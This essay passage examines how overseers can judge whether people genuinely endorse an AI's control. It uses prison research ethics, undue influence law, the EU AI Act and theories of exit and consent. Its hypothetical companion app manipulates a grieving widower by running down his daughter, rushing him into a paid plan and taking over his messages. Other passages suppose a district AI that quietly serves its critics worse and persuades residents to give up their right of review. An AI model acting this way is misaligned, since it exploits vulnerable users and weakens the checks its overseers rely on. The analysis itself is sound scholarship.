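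The claim that deprivation compromised the prisoners' freedom is also disputable. Cornel West, in another paper for the Commission, classed the invitations as bribery rather than coercion, because they worked through incentives and left the prisoner a choice. West still thought that a prisoner with so few alternatives had a poor basis for choosing rationally. The Commission's members saw plenty of evidence of bad conditions, but much less evidence that particular men would have refused under better conditions.

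The points about captivity and secrecy hold even if every prisoner sincerely agreed, so the conclusion is more convincing as a judgement about prisons than about the prisoners' sincerity. It was also partly a compromise, because some Commission members opposed all research unrelated to prisoners' health and agreed to allow it only under strict standards. The Commission also said that if prisons became less coercive and shared burdens more fairly, respect and justice would count in favour of letting prisoners volunteer.

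### What a prison had to prove

Low-risk studies of imprisonment itself, and research likely to improve the health of the prisoners taking part, needed only the approval of a review committee that included prisoners or their advocates. The Commission wanted stricter standards for other research, including phase 1 drug tests, which had to meet an important scientific need, have compelling reasons for using prisoners and distribute the burdens fairly. It also listed what a prison must offer before anyone could treat consent there as voluntary enough.

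Prisoners had to be able to write to outsiders without censorship and speak privately with lawyers, inspectors and the review committee. A grievance committee of elected prisoners, advocates and people from the community had to be able to get complaints resolved. Living conditions had to meet 17 standards, from working toilets and accredited medical care to frequent visits, and one standard required that prisoners be offered other work at pay comparable to the research. Parole boards could not take participation into account, and prisoners had to be certain of this. An accrediting office would inspect the prison and keep monitoring it. Those who wanted to do the research bore the burden of proof, which makes sense when they and the prison hold most of the evidence.

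Fair pay was hard to set. At a hospital in Indianapolis, the drug company Eli Lilly paid volunteers from outside prison $7 a day and prisoners $3 for the same types of study. Paying prisoners $7 might have tempted them too much to consider the risk, but paying them $3 let the company use their bodies cheaply. The Commission suggested charging companies the full rate and either putting the difference into a fund for all prisoners or holding it until release. Roy Branson, an ethicist who advised the members, thought that whoever ran such a fund could use it to pressure prisoners, and he recommended a moratorium.

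The federal health department issued rules in 1978 (45 CFR 46 Subpart C) for research that it conducted or funded. They allowed four kinds: low-risk studies of imprisonment and criminal behaviour, low-risk studies of prisons as institutions, research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners, and research likely to improve the subjects' own health or well-being. This ruled out ordinary phase 1 trials, however good the prison. A review board that included a prisoner or prisoners' representative also had to find, among other things, that free volunteers would accept the risks and that taking part would not affect parole. The benefits of joining could not be so large, compared with ordinary life in that prison, that they impaired a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks.

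Subpart C dropped the 1976 report's requirement of decent living conditions. It compared the benefits of taking part in research with living conditions in that prison, so researchers could offer less where conditions were worse. When the Food and Drug Administration adopted a similar rule for drug testing in 1980, prisoners in Michigan sued for the right to take part in trials, and the agency suspended the rule the next year. Going to court to stay in a drug trial takes far more effort than telling a visitor that you like it.

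### Louis Smith changes his mind

A Michigan case from 1973 shows what happened to one man's consent when his situation changed. In 1955 a court had committed Louis Smith to a state hospital, without a trial, on charges of murdering and raping a nurse. In October 1972 he signed a form agreeing to experimental brain surgery meant to control aggression. Two review committees approved the surgery. A legal services lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, heard of the plan and sued, and the state withdrew the project's funding.

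In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), the Wayne County Circuit Court held that consent must be competent, knowing and voluntary, and that a patient detained against his will could not give such consent to experimental psychosurgery. Smith had lived for 17 years in a place where staff decided whether he could have a lamp or go on a picnic with his family, and his release might depend on seeming cooperative. Andrew Watson, a psychiatrist who testified, preferred the word "pressure" to "coercion" because nobody had necessarily meant to force anyone. The judges still thought the pressure was enough to make consent invalid.

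The doctors' lawyer argued that a competent doctor can get almost any patient to agree to almost anything, so judges should examine each consent individually instead of ruling out a whole class of patients. The court replied that if free patients find it hard to give informed consent, detained ones must find it harder. It still allowed detained patients to consent to accepted brain operations, such as the removal of a tumour. In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, a law review comment on the ruling, Gold (2017) explains that the legal standard stays the same and the scrutiny increases with the risk. Gold also objects that the judges found Smith's competence impaired without any evidence that he was mentally unable to understand the operation.

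Smith probably withdrew his consent when release was in sight but had not yet happened. According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Brain on Trial*, he told the court on 27 March that he had changed his mind, four days after the judges had declared his detention unconstitutional, and he was still living in an institution some weeks later. One footnote in the court's opinion also places the withdrawal during the trial. Another places it after his return to the community, which supports the simpler story often told, in which a man agrees while locked up and refuses once free.

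By then Smith had also read articles and a book about psychosurgery and become more aware of the risks. Slovenko's *Psychosurgery* reports that Smith said nobody had pressured him, but that he had agreed in order to show that he was cooperative and to improve his chances of release. Slovenko, a professor of law and psychiatry, had sat on the committee that approved the consent, so he had little reason to play down its merits. Smith withdrew his consent after his prospects and his knowledge had both improved at about the same time, so nobody can say which of them changed his mind.

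That January, Slovenko had asked Smith whether he would want the surgery if he were not confined. Smith said yes, if testing showed that it would help. The testing never took place, so he did not strictly contradict himself later, but his answer falsely reassured the committee. The district council may get equally misleading answers if it asks residents whether they would still approve of the AI's control if they could opt out without penalty. It would learn more by removing the penalty for some residents and then asking them again.

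The doctors' side pointed out that 13 other patients had written to say they did not want the operation, which seemed to show that detained patients could refuse. The court called this irrelevant, partly because nobody had tried to obtain those patients' consent. The letters have some value as evidence because they show that confinement had not made everyone compliant. But according to Slovenko, the patients wrote to Kaimowitz after he had sued. Writing to a lawyer who is already fighting the hospital takes less courage than refusing a doctor who may one day recommend your release.

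### Asking prisoners whether they felt coerced

Later researchers asked prisoners themselves. One team, including the sociologist Charles Lidz, interviewed men and women who had joined clinical studies in the jails and prisons of one US state. *Using Prisoners as Research Subjects Raises Ethical Concerns* quotes the team's finding that no participant reported feeling coerced into a study, and that most said they had been told, some repeatedly, that they could refuse without consequences. In *Exploitation of prisoners in clinical research*, Christopher, Stein and Johnson analysed the views of 70 prisoners enrolled in six studies. A minority agreed with statements that suggested exploitation, and all but one thought prisoners should have more access to research.

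In The Hastings Center's *How Can Research with Prisoners Be Done Ethically?*, Lidz defends a narrow definition of coercion, on which a researcher coerces prisoners only by threatening to make their present situation worse. Keramet Reiter had objected that when prisons provide so little, a study that offers treatment or meets basic needs may be coercive even without a threat. Lidz agreed that prisoners are treated badly, but thought researchers should be responsible for how they treat people, not for the whole prison system. Both can be right, because Lidz is judging the researcher's conduct and Reiter is judging the prisoner's circumstances. An overseer deciding whether consent is genuine needs to know about those circumstances as well as the conduct of whoever asked for it.

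Lidz also admitted that the sample was biased, because it contained only people who had agreed to take part. Of the 800 to 900 interviews he and his colleagues had done over the years, about 15 were with people who had refused other studies. We can therefore learn little from these results about anyone who felt coerced and stayed away from interviewers. The results still have some value, because a significant minority of participants did report pressure not to join, including fears that staff would mistreat them or that everyone would find out.

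Oppressive conditions can therefore suppress a sincere yes as well as produce an insincere one. If the district's residents came to treat approval of the AI as disloyalty to the care workers it replaced, some who valued the AI would keep quiet, and the council would underestimate support for it. In *Perceptions of persons deprived of liberty regarding tuberculosis vaccine research*, imprisoned people in focus groups insisted on their right to choose. "Whether I participate in this study is my decision", said one woman, who explained that it was her health.

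### The cost of refusing to believe them

In 1997, eight of the estimated 9,456 people with HIV in New York State's prisons were in clinical trials. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) uses this example in its case for changing the federal rules. In the 1970s, taking part in research mostly meant risk and discomfort, and fairness meant not placing too much of that burden on prisoners. Since then, AIDS activists had fought to get into trials, because a trial could be the only way to get a promising drug. Studies had also tended to find that patients in clinical trials did better than those outside them. Rules written to protect prisoners from the burdens of research might therefore now be preventing them from getting treatment.

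The Institute of Medicine said only that such rules "may be responsible" for the decline, and there are other plausible causes. Eight states and the federal Bureau of Prisons had moved to abandon research in prisons by 1976, before Subpart C existed, and prisons can turn researchers away because of cost or security. But prisoners who aren't invited into a trial lose the chance of treatment, whatever the reason.

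The 2007 report argued that regulators had focused too much on consent and too little on what research did to people. It proposed dropping the fixed list of permitted categories and weighing the risks and benefits of each study. Under one approach it discussed, only health benefits from the research itself would count, so a company could not make a dangerous trial look acceptable by paying well. The committee did not want to trust researchers to police themselves, and it proposed independent advocates for prisoners in research. It was also uneasy about a ban that would take away an option well-informed prisoners might want and probably not improve their circumstances.

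Weighing a trial's risks and benefits shows how much harm a mistake about consent could do, but not whether the prisoners endorse the research. If a trial offers an effective treatment at little risk, a review board can allow it even if it is unsure how free the prisoners' consent is. In Smith's case, the operation was irreversible and its benefit speculative, so the same doubt was a reason to stop. The council could likewise judge each of the AI's powers separately, because doubtful consent matters less when the AI books plumbers than when it can stop someone's benefits.

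### The same conditions in the district

Most of the 1976 conditions have a counterpart that the council could check.

| Condition for a prison | Counterpart in the district |
|---|---|
| Uncensored contact with outsiders, and private interviews | Residents can reach councillors, lawyers and journalists through channels that the AI neither runs nor reads |
| An effective grievance committee with elected prisoners | An elected residents' panel can have the AI's decisions reversed |
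| Decent living conditions for everyone | Everyone gets a minimum of care visits and urgent repairs, including those who opt out |
| Other work at comparable pay | A council officer can arrange similar services at a similar speed |
| No link between research and parole | The allocation system never learns how a named resident answered |
| The burden of proof on researchers | The system's operator shows that all this is in place before the council relies on the 92% |

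These safeguards work only if residents believe in them. Matthew Myers of the American Civil Liberties Union's prison project told the Commission that prisoners might think taking part in research would help them get released, whatever the official policy was. The woman who fears for her mother's care will keep ticking "approve" if she doesn't trust the leaflet that promises confidentiality. The council should therefore have an independent interviewer ask residents what they think would happen to someone who disapproved.

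It is also harder to keep information from the AI than from a parole board. At Jackson, the prison could leave the drug trials out of a man's file. An AI that handles repairs, shifts and care visits could probably guess who dislikes it from complaints, cancelled appointments and the tone of messages, even without seeing the survey. To keep criticism of the AI from affecting the service residents get, the council would have to check whether critics are served worse than comparable residents, and publish the results.

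The comparison with prison fails in several respects. Residents have committed no crime, can vote out the council and may be able to move away. Many use the AI for little more than the occasional repair, so their approval should not be treated like that of a man who has spent 17 years in a locked hospital. But the district may be worse than Jackson in one way, because its AI both provides the services and runs the survey about them, whereas the drug companies at Jackson did not decide who got parole or which cell a man slept in. In that respect the district is closer to Walla Walla, where, after their listeners left for the day, prisoners stayed under the control of the group they had praised.

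The burden of proof is harder to transfer from prisons to the district's AI. When a prison failed the test, the research stopped, and drug companies could look for volunteers elsewhere. If the AI fails, someone still has to allocate care visits. The old housing office would probably take over, and nobody has shown that residents endorsed its control either. The council would have to apply the same conditions to both systems before it could say which has the better claim to residents' approval.

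## Undue influence: agreement obtained through trust and dependence

People also agree to things because somebody they trust suggested it, or because they could not manage without that person's help. Nobody threatens them, and they are free to leave. For more than two centuries, English courts have cancelled some of these agreements for undue influence, the misuse of a position of trust, authority or dependence to obtain agreement. Most people who rely on an AI are closer to this situation than to a prisoner's, since they usually get on well with it.

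### Influence without threats

The leading English case, *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), is about wives who put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. The House of Lords decided eight such cases together. In seven, a bank was trying to enforce its rights over the house, and the wife argued that her husband had obtained her signature improperly. In the eighth, the wife was suing the solicitor who had advised her.

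Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all five judges supported, described two kinds of misconduct. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other is abuse of trust, which can happen without any pressure. A woman who trusts her husband to look after the family's money is inclined to agree to whatever he proposes, so he may get her signature without having to argue for it as a stranger would. He abuses her trust if he then puts his own interests before hers. Courts therefore ask "how the intention was produced", a phrase Nicholls took from an 1807 judgment.

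An overseer who wants to know whether people endorse an AI's control has to ask much the same question, but the court's task is narrower because it only has to decide whether one agreement should stand.

### How the burden of proof shifts

Direct evidence of undue influence is rare, since most of it happens in private. English courts get round this by moving the burden of proof in stages:

1. The person who wants to cancel the agreement shows that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that he had gained power over her in some other way. Courts take this for granted between parent and child, solicitor and client, or doctor and patient, but a wife has to prove it.
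2. She shows that the transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in such a relationship do not readily account for it.
3. The court may then presume that he used undue influence.
4. He can rebut the presumption with evidence that she decided independently. Usually this means that someone with no stake in the matter had explained to her what she was doing.

The requirement that a transaction call for an explanation keeps courts from presuming undue influence behind many ordinary gifts. Nicholls thought people would rightly ridicule a law that presumed it whenever a child gave a parent a Christmas present. He also thought a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts was not normally suspicious, because both of them may live off the business. Four of the eight wives, not including Mrs Etridge, won in the House of Lords.

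In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the Court of Appeal considered a gift that plainly called for an explanation. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in his seventies, had come to rely on a neighbour, Susan Osborn, who shopped for him and brought him meals. He offered her his savings several times, and she politely said nothing. When he offered again from his hospital bed in 1999, she accepted and cashed in his investments for £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets. Nobody told him the total, or that the sale would leave him owing almost £50,000 in tax with about £27,000 in cash to pay it. He died that November, and a cousin sued.

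The trial judge found that the gift had been Pritler's own idea and that Osborn had not pressed him. The Court of Appeal accepted these findings but cancelled the gift because Pritler had never had the chance to think about it with the facts in front of him. One of the judges quoted a legal textbook that says "the problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence", although Pritler lacked both.

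If a resident of the district depends on the AI and approves of its quick repairs, her dependence alone is no reason to doubt her approval. The council should look more closely at her agreement if she accepts something a person in her position would not ordinarily want, such as giving up her right to appeal against a cut in her benefits.

### Miss Allcard and the Sisters of the Poor

In 1868 a London clergyman introduced Miss Allcard, a 26-year-old who had inherited money from her father, to an Anglican sisterhood called the Sisters of the Poor. Allen (2022) recounts in *Allcard v Skinner* that she joined in 1870 and over the next few years gave large sums and railway stock to the head of the sisterhood, Miss Skinner. In 1879 she left and became a Roman Catholic, and in 1885 she sued for the return of her property.

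Sisters took a vow of poverty and promised obedience. Under the rules, they had to treat their superior's voice as the voice of God and could not seek outside advice without her consent. Yet Ridge (2003), in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence*, stresses that the appeal judges thought the superior, Miss Skinner, had behaved with complete propriety. She had deceived nobody and kept none of the money for herself.

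The first judge, Kekewich, ruled that Miss Allcard had acted freely, because she had known what the vows meant when she took them and had discussed the matter with her brother, a barrister. The Court of Appeal considered only the railway stock she handed over in 1874, and asked how free she was then. By that time she was living under the rule of obedience and could not consult an outsider without permission, so the court presumed undue influence, and Miss Skinner could not rebut the presumption. Kekewich had remarked that Miss Allcard would have treated any advice against the gift as a temptation from the devil, but the appeal judges thought she should still have had the chance to hear it.

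Someone may sign up for an AI service after careful thought and depend on it a year later. Her initial agreement is good evidence of her state of mind at the time, but it does not show that her later agreement is independent.

Miss Allcard still lost, because she had waited about six years after leaving. Under an earlier ruling, *The Lindsay Petroleum Company v Hurd and Others* (1874), delay can defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed if the person's conduct amounts to giving the claim up, or if it has put the other side in a position where a late claim would be unfair. Both grounds counted against her, because the sisterhood had spent most of her money on charity, with her help, and she had been free since 1879 to take advice and ask for the rest. Lord Justice Lindley thought that by doing nothing in those circumstances she had in effect confirmed the gifts. Lord Justice Cotton disagreed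 and would have let her recover part of the property.

The court gave weight to her silence only after she left. Law Journals' *Evans & ors v Lloyd & anr* (2013), a summary of a much later English case, reports the same view, that failing to object while a relationship of influence lasts does not make a gift secure. On this reasoning, ten years of quiet use by someone who still depends on an AI confirms very little, and five years of contentment with the arrangement after that person has moved elsewhere would be much better evidence.

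Even Miss Allcard's silence may not have been entirely independent, because she may have left one influence for another. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that her first Catholic director, the priest who guided her after she left, had talked her out of reclaiming the money.

The doctrine can also overturn choices that people meant. Ridge describes an Australian case, *Quek v Beggs* (1990), in which a dying woman gave most of her property to her Baptist pastor. He and his wife had cared for her through her illness, and she had broken with her children. She never changed her mind. Her children sued after her death, and the court cancelled the gifts because nothing had rebutted the presumption of undue influence. She might have made the same gifts after a long talk with a lawyer. A finding of presumed undue influence means only that nobody has shown the choice to be independent, so a council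 that borrows the doctrine should not report it as proof that residents secretly object.

### What independent advice has to involve

A bank that lends to a husband usually does not know what he said to his wife at home. Nicholls did not expect it to find out, because questioning every wife about her marriage would cost a lot, rarely establish what had happened and outrage most of them. The House of Lords instead set a very low threshold, under which the bank has to take steps to make it less likely that a husband has misled or overborne his wife whenever she offers to guarantee his debts. *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025), a barrister's review, covers *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*, a June 2025 Supreme Court decision that extended this threshold to joint loans used partly to pay off one partner's own debts.

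Banks generally meet the requirement by asking for written confirmation from a solicitor who has advised the wife. Her lawyers in *Etridge* called the existing system a charade, and Nicholls agreed that some of the advice had been perfunctory. He therefore set out what a solicitor must do at a minimum:

- meet her in person, without her husband, and use plain language
- tell her why he is there, including that the bank will rely on his advice if she later says she was misled
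- explain that she could lose her home or go bankrupt, how much she would owe, and that the bank might increase the loan without asking her
- discuss what else could repay the debt if the business failed
- make clear that the decision is hers alone, and ask whether she wants to go ahead or would like him to negotiate better terms

The bank has to give the solicitor the financial details he needs, and he should refuse to confirm anything without them. If he thinks the guarantee is a bad idea, he should tell the guarantor and explain why, but he cannot normally veto it. She is free to sign an unwise document for her own reasons. He should refuse to act only if someone is obviously doing her a grievous wrong.

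Nicholls admitted that a woman who has received advice can understand every clause and still sign because she cannot refuse her husband, so a court has to look at all the evidence before it concludes that the advice freed her from his influence. He also let the same solicitor act for both husband and wife, mainly to save money, as long as there was no conflict of interest. This is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "independent", but he answered that a solicitor who advises the wife owes his duties in that work to her alone, and that she can sue him if he fails in them.

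The district council's position is similar to the bank's because it wants to rely on agreements that the AI obtained in thousands of private exchanges that the council did not witness. Like the bank, it could offer advice to every resident who is about to give up a right or give the AI a new power. Residents would then not have to answer insulting questions about whether their opinions were their own.

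### High pressure on a tired man

American courts have also found undue influence without a relationship of trust. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a Californian primary-school teacher, Donald Odorizzi, wanted to withdraw his resignation. Police had arrested him in June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity, which was then a crime. According to his complaint, he had gone 40 hours without sleep when the school superintendent and his headteacher came to his flat. They said they had his interests at heart and there was no time to see a lawyer. They told him that if he resigned at once, nobody would hear of the arrest, but otherwise the district would dismiss him and publicise it. He signed the resignation. A court dismissed the charges the next month, but the district refused to take him back.

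The appeal court held that the district had not coerced him, because it had a legal right, and even a duty, to start dismissal proceedings. It also rejected his claims of fraud and mistake. But it described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", and listed seven signs that usually accompany it:

1. discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time
2. completion of the deal in an unusual place
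3. insistence on finishing at once
4. extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay
5. several persuaders against one person
6. no independent adviser on the weaker side
7. statements that there is no time to consult one

No single sign is decisive, but several together suggest excessive pressure. One of the court's examples was an estate agent who arrived at a landowner's house at one in the morning with four other people and told her that a deal would collapse unless she signed immediately. By contrast, a shopper who regrets buying a dress cannot return it just because the saleswoman was charming.

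The judges described how the school district could have sought Odorizzi's resignation properly. It could have called him in during office hours a day or two later, explained the law, mentioned resignation as one option and given him overnight to talk to anyone he liked. He might have resigned anyway, and the resignation would have been much harder to challenge. The court was deciding only whether he had a case to argue, so it made no finding on whether the events he alleged had happened.

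### California's four criteria

In January 2014, a new definition of undue influence took effect in California's laws on inheritance and on the abuse of elderly and dependent adults. *Undue Influence* (Quinn and Heisler, 2019) traces the definition to a 2010 study that found the same features recurring in legal cases and in social workers' accounts of coercive persuasion. *Section 15610.70* (LegalFix, 2019) defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity", and it requires courts to consider four factors.

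The vulnerability criterion covers illness, emotional distress, isolation and dependency, and whether the influencer knew or should have known of them. Apparent authority may come from being a relative, carer, professional or spiritual adviser. Tactics include controlling a person's contacts, information or sleep, and using affection or intimidation. FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* also lists haste, secrecy, claims of expertise and initiating the change as tactics. The last criterion, the equity of the result, covers what the person lost, whether the result departs from what they wanted before, and whether the other side gave fair value. An unfair result alone does not prove undue influence.

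An overseer could look for signs of each criterion in records of how people use an AI, though every sign can also have an innocent cause.

| Criterion | Signs in AI use | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user mentions grief, debt or having nobody else to talk to, or panics when the service is down | People often look for help in a bad month and then recover |
| Apparent authority | The user asks the AI for permission, or drops an objection as soon as the AI disagrees | The AI may have been right |
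| Tactics | The AI flatters, creates urgency, runs down other advisers or proposes changes nobody asked for | Some deadlines are real and some praise is deserved |
| Equity of the result | The operator gains money, data or power while the user loses contacts or rights | The user may be paying a fair price for something she values |

In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that users were vulnerable or treated the AI as an authority. These signs show that someone could take advantage of a person. To find out whether anyone did, the overseer also has to examine what the AI wrote and who gained from it.

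### A widower and his companion app

In a hypothetical case, a widower of 68 talks to a companion app for several hours every night. He asks its opinion on most things and often tells it that it knows best. At one in the morning on his wedding anniversary, he mentions that his daughter has texted that he should get out more. The app replies that she has never understood him the way it does. It offers to read and answer his messages from now on, so that they stop upsetting him. The feature comes with the annual plan, which costs €90 until the morning and €180 after. He accepts, and the next day he gives the app five stars.

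All four criteria point towards undue influence. He is grieving and isolated, and the operator could have known this because he told the app. He treats the app as an authority. The app started the change, hurried him and disparaged the one person likely to object. The company gets €90 and a customer who is less likely to leave, while he may lose touch with his daughter. His five-star rating is therefore very weak evidence that he endorses the app's control over his messages, even if it accurately records that he enjoyed the evening.

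Now suppose he has arthritis and finds typing painful. One afternoon he asks whether the app could write his replies. The app suggests that he wait a day before deciding and tell his daughter, and it shows him every message before sending it. He is as lonely as before and trusts the app just as much. But the tactics and the result are different, so an overseer should probably believe him when he says he likes the arrangement. An overseer who disregarded his answer because he is a lonely widower would be treating his grief as if it had taken away his judgement.

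The signs from *Odorizzi* need adjusting for an app. It was odd for an estate agent to call on a landowner at one in the morning, but an app is available at all hours and is usually already in the bedroom. Many people also talk to it at night because that is when they are lonely. The hour alone proves less than it did in the landowner's case. It matters more that the app, not the user, raised the subject of money at that hour.

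### Giving up the right of review

Suppose the AI offers every resident of the district repairs two days sooner if they give up the right to have a council officer review its decisions. Within a week, 600 of the 1,000 adults accept.

Nearly all of them regard the AI as an authority on the queue because it runs the queue, but they differ in how vulnerable they are and what they stand to lose. A healthy man who needs a plumber twice a year has given up little and got something useful in return, so his acceptance needs no special explanation. A woman who lives on disability benefit has given up her only protection against a wrong decision that could leave her without food. If she accepted within minutes of a message that called the review process slow and confusing, the council should suspect that she agreed because of the message rather than her own judgement.

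The council could let the waiver stand for repairs and suspend it for benefits until each resident has seen an adviser, rather than cancel all 600 agreements. Some residents will still want to sign, and under the rule in *Etridge* that is their decision. The wheelchair user, for example, might take the form to a law centre, hear that it is a poor bargain and sign anyway because he never wants to deal with the old housing office again.

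The result is also unfair in a non-financial way, because each waiver removes a check on the AI. The AI gains power over residents by presenting the waiver as a convenience. If the council then counts the 600 acceptances as a vote of confidence, it rewards the AI for writing an effective message.

### Influence without an intention to exploit

An AI may manipulate people without trying to exploit them. It has no money to gain, and it is unclear whether it has intentions of the relevant kind, but a developer can produce a manipulative system without anyone wanting one. For example, training on users' thumbs-up ratings can make a system flatter people more, even if every engineer dislikes the flattery.

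The English doctrine copes fairly well with influence that involves no wrongdoing. Osborn's lawyer argued that a court should not presume undue influence against someone who had done nothing sinister. The Court of Appeal doubted that she had been blameless, since she lied about the money after Pritler died, but it held that good conduct would not have saved the gift. The court intervenes to protect relationships of trust from abuse, and it need not find that anyone did wrong. In *Allcard*, Lord Justice Bowen called the rule a fetter on the conscience of the recipient. With a companion app, the recipient is the company, which can decide whether to keep selling annual plans to grieving people at night.

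Developers can also measure influence without determining what the AI intends. Suppose a company randomly assigns similar users to receive the same offer either at one in the morning or at noon. If 30% accept at night and 8% accept at noon, then at least 22 of every 30 people who accepted at night would have refused at noon. The figure could be higher, because some people might accept only at noon. The company would still have to judge which answer was better considered, since people could be too busy at noon to read the offer.

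### Advice from another copy of the same model

A company or council that wants to provide independent advice cheaply will be tempted to use an AI adviser, which may be another copy of the model that proposed the agreement. Because it has a different name and a separate chat window, a resident might reasonably take it for a second opinion.

A copy of the first AI is likely to make similar mistakes, however. Suppose the first AI misdescribes 20 of every 100 agreements. An independent adviser who misses one error in ten would let two of those 20 through. A copy that shares most of the first AI's blind spots might miss eight in ten and let 16 through. The resident would also be more confident because two advisers had agreed.

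When Nicholls allowed one solicitor to advise both spouses, he relied on the solicitor's personal duty to the wife and on her right to sue. His reasoning does not directly support letting one model advise both sides, because a second copy of the model has no professional licence that it could lose. The company that supplies the model could accept such a duty by contract, but it would have a conflict of interest if it also profited from the agreement.

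A copy can still be useful. If the first AI went wrong because of something in a long conversation, such as weeks of praise that drifted into flattery, a fresh copy that has seen only the contract may notice the problem. It would be much less likely to notice an error that came from training. The council could measure how many errors the copy catches by planting known ones in sample agreements and comparing its results with those of human advisers and models from other developers. It should also check whether the human advisers rely on the same model, because a solicitor who pastes the agreement into it and reads out the answer adds little independence.

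### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Undue influence law lets a court undo a single agreement after it is made, whereas the European Union's AI Act is meant to keep some manipulative systems off the market. Article 5 of the Act has prohibited two relevant practices since 2 February 2025.

Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or reasonably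 likely significant harm, but not proof of deception.

Under the Act's preamble, a provider need not have intended the harm, and the harm can build up over time, but ordinary lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. A provider might still argue that a technique that emerged from training, without anyone designing it, cannot be "purposefully" manipulative. A regulator could reply that the Act covers effects as well as aims.

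These thresholds are considerably higher than those of undue influence. The widower's €90 would probably not count as significant harm, though months of isolation from his daughter might. Article 5(1)(b) could cover him because of his age, but it does not list grief or loneliness, so a widower of 40 would have to argue that they amount to a specific social situation. A companion app could therefore comply with Article 5 and still obtain approval from which an overseer could learn almost nothing.

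Breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but several member states were late in naming them, and courts have had little opportunity to settle what "significant harm" or "appreciably impairing" means. European regulators can also use other laws against companion apps. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million under EU data protection rules because the company had processed users' data without a proper legal basis and had failed to keep children out.

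## What the ability to leave does and does not show

Staying is evidence of endorsement only if people who don't endorse the AI's control would leave, and many of them might not. A company can still answer doubts about its users' approval by pointing out that they are free to leave. The widower can delete his companion app at any time, and any resident of the district can fill in the opt-out form. Overseers also have more data on continued use than on any other approval signal, because everyone who stays supplies it without answering a question.

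### Hume's sleeping passenger

The idea that staying amounts to consent is at least as old as Plato's *Crito*. Socrates, awaiting execution in Athens, refuses to escape partly because he could have moved to another city at any time and never did. John Locke gave the best-known modern version in 1689. He held that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory, even just by travelling freely on its roads, tacitly consents to obey it.

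David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on low wages has no free choice about leaving his country. Hume compared this to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on the ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he jumped off. He also thought that staying can express consent only if a person believes the choice is his. Most people born under an established government never believe it is. Similarly, someone whose phone came with an AI assistant already switched on may never have considered whether to keep it.

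Hume accepted that some people consent by staying. His best example was a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and laws. A woman who compares three budgeting assistants, reads what each one does with her money and picks one is in much the same position. So an overseer should ask how people came under an AI's control as well as how easily they could leave.

Hume asked whether people owe obedience, while an overseer wants to know what they think. The passenger may love sailing and admire the captain, but his staying on board doesn't show this, because he would have stayed anyway.

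### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what it is. They can learn what it is when people complain, but complaining takes effort, and managers have more reason to listen to people who could leave.

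The Nigerian railways puzzled Hirschman because they kept performing badly even though lorries were taking their business. He concluded that the customers who cared most about quality had switched to lorries, so the railways lost their most effective critics, while public money replaced the lost revenue. Being able to leave easily can therefore weaken the pressure that complaints put on an organization to improve.

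The ability to leave changes who is left to answer a survey. Suppose 1,000 people use an AI service and 700 of them approve of it. If 200 of the 300 critics leave, approval rises from 70% to 87.5% even though the service hasn't changed. An overseer can correct for this by surveying people who left in the past year along with those who stayed.

If nobody can leave, there are no departures to count, and complaining is riskier because the person who complains will still depend on the AI afterward. Few complaints could then mean that people are content or that they are afraid to complain. Complaints are also ambiguous when people can leave. Hirschman thought that loyalty makes people put off leaving and argue for improvements, so someone who complains about an assistant every week may endorse it more than someone who quietly cancels.

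### Daisy, Wendy and the reasons for staying

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti separates being free to leave from staying willingly. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn, 2008) retells her example of two cities. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She wants to leave but stays because she would die on the way. Nobody prevents her from going, so in Olsaretti's sense she is free to leave, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives contentedly in a city surrounded by a wire fence that nobody can get through. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because the fence is not her reason for staying.

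According to Olsaretti, a choice is non-voluntary if and only if a person makes it because she believes her alternatives are unacceptable. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, points out that a person with only terrible alternatives can still choose voluntarily, if she would have made the same choice with good ones available. Suppose Daisy stays in her city only because the desert around it would kill her, while her neighbour, who would die there too, stays because she loves the city. The neighbour stays voluntarily and Daisy does not, but an observer who saw only that neither woman leaves could not tell which was which.

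The man who got his wheelchair ramp may be in Wendy's position. If the council abolished the opt-out, he would stay for the same reasons as before. The council could no longer learn anything from his staying, but he would endorse the AI's control as much as he ever did. An overseer who assumes that people who can't leave don't want to stay would be wrong about him. A company would also be wrong to assume that Daisy wants to stay just because she can leave.

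People's beliefs about their options also matter. In one of Colburn's cases, Hilda, a bank manager, opens the safe because she thinks a robber's gun is loaded. The gun is empty, but she still acts non-voluntarily. An opt-out is of little use to a resident who has never heard of it, or who wrongly expects the AI to punish her for using it.

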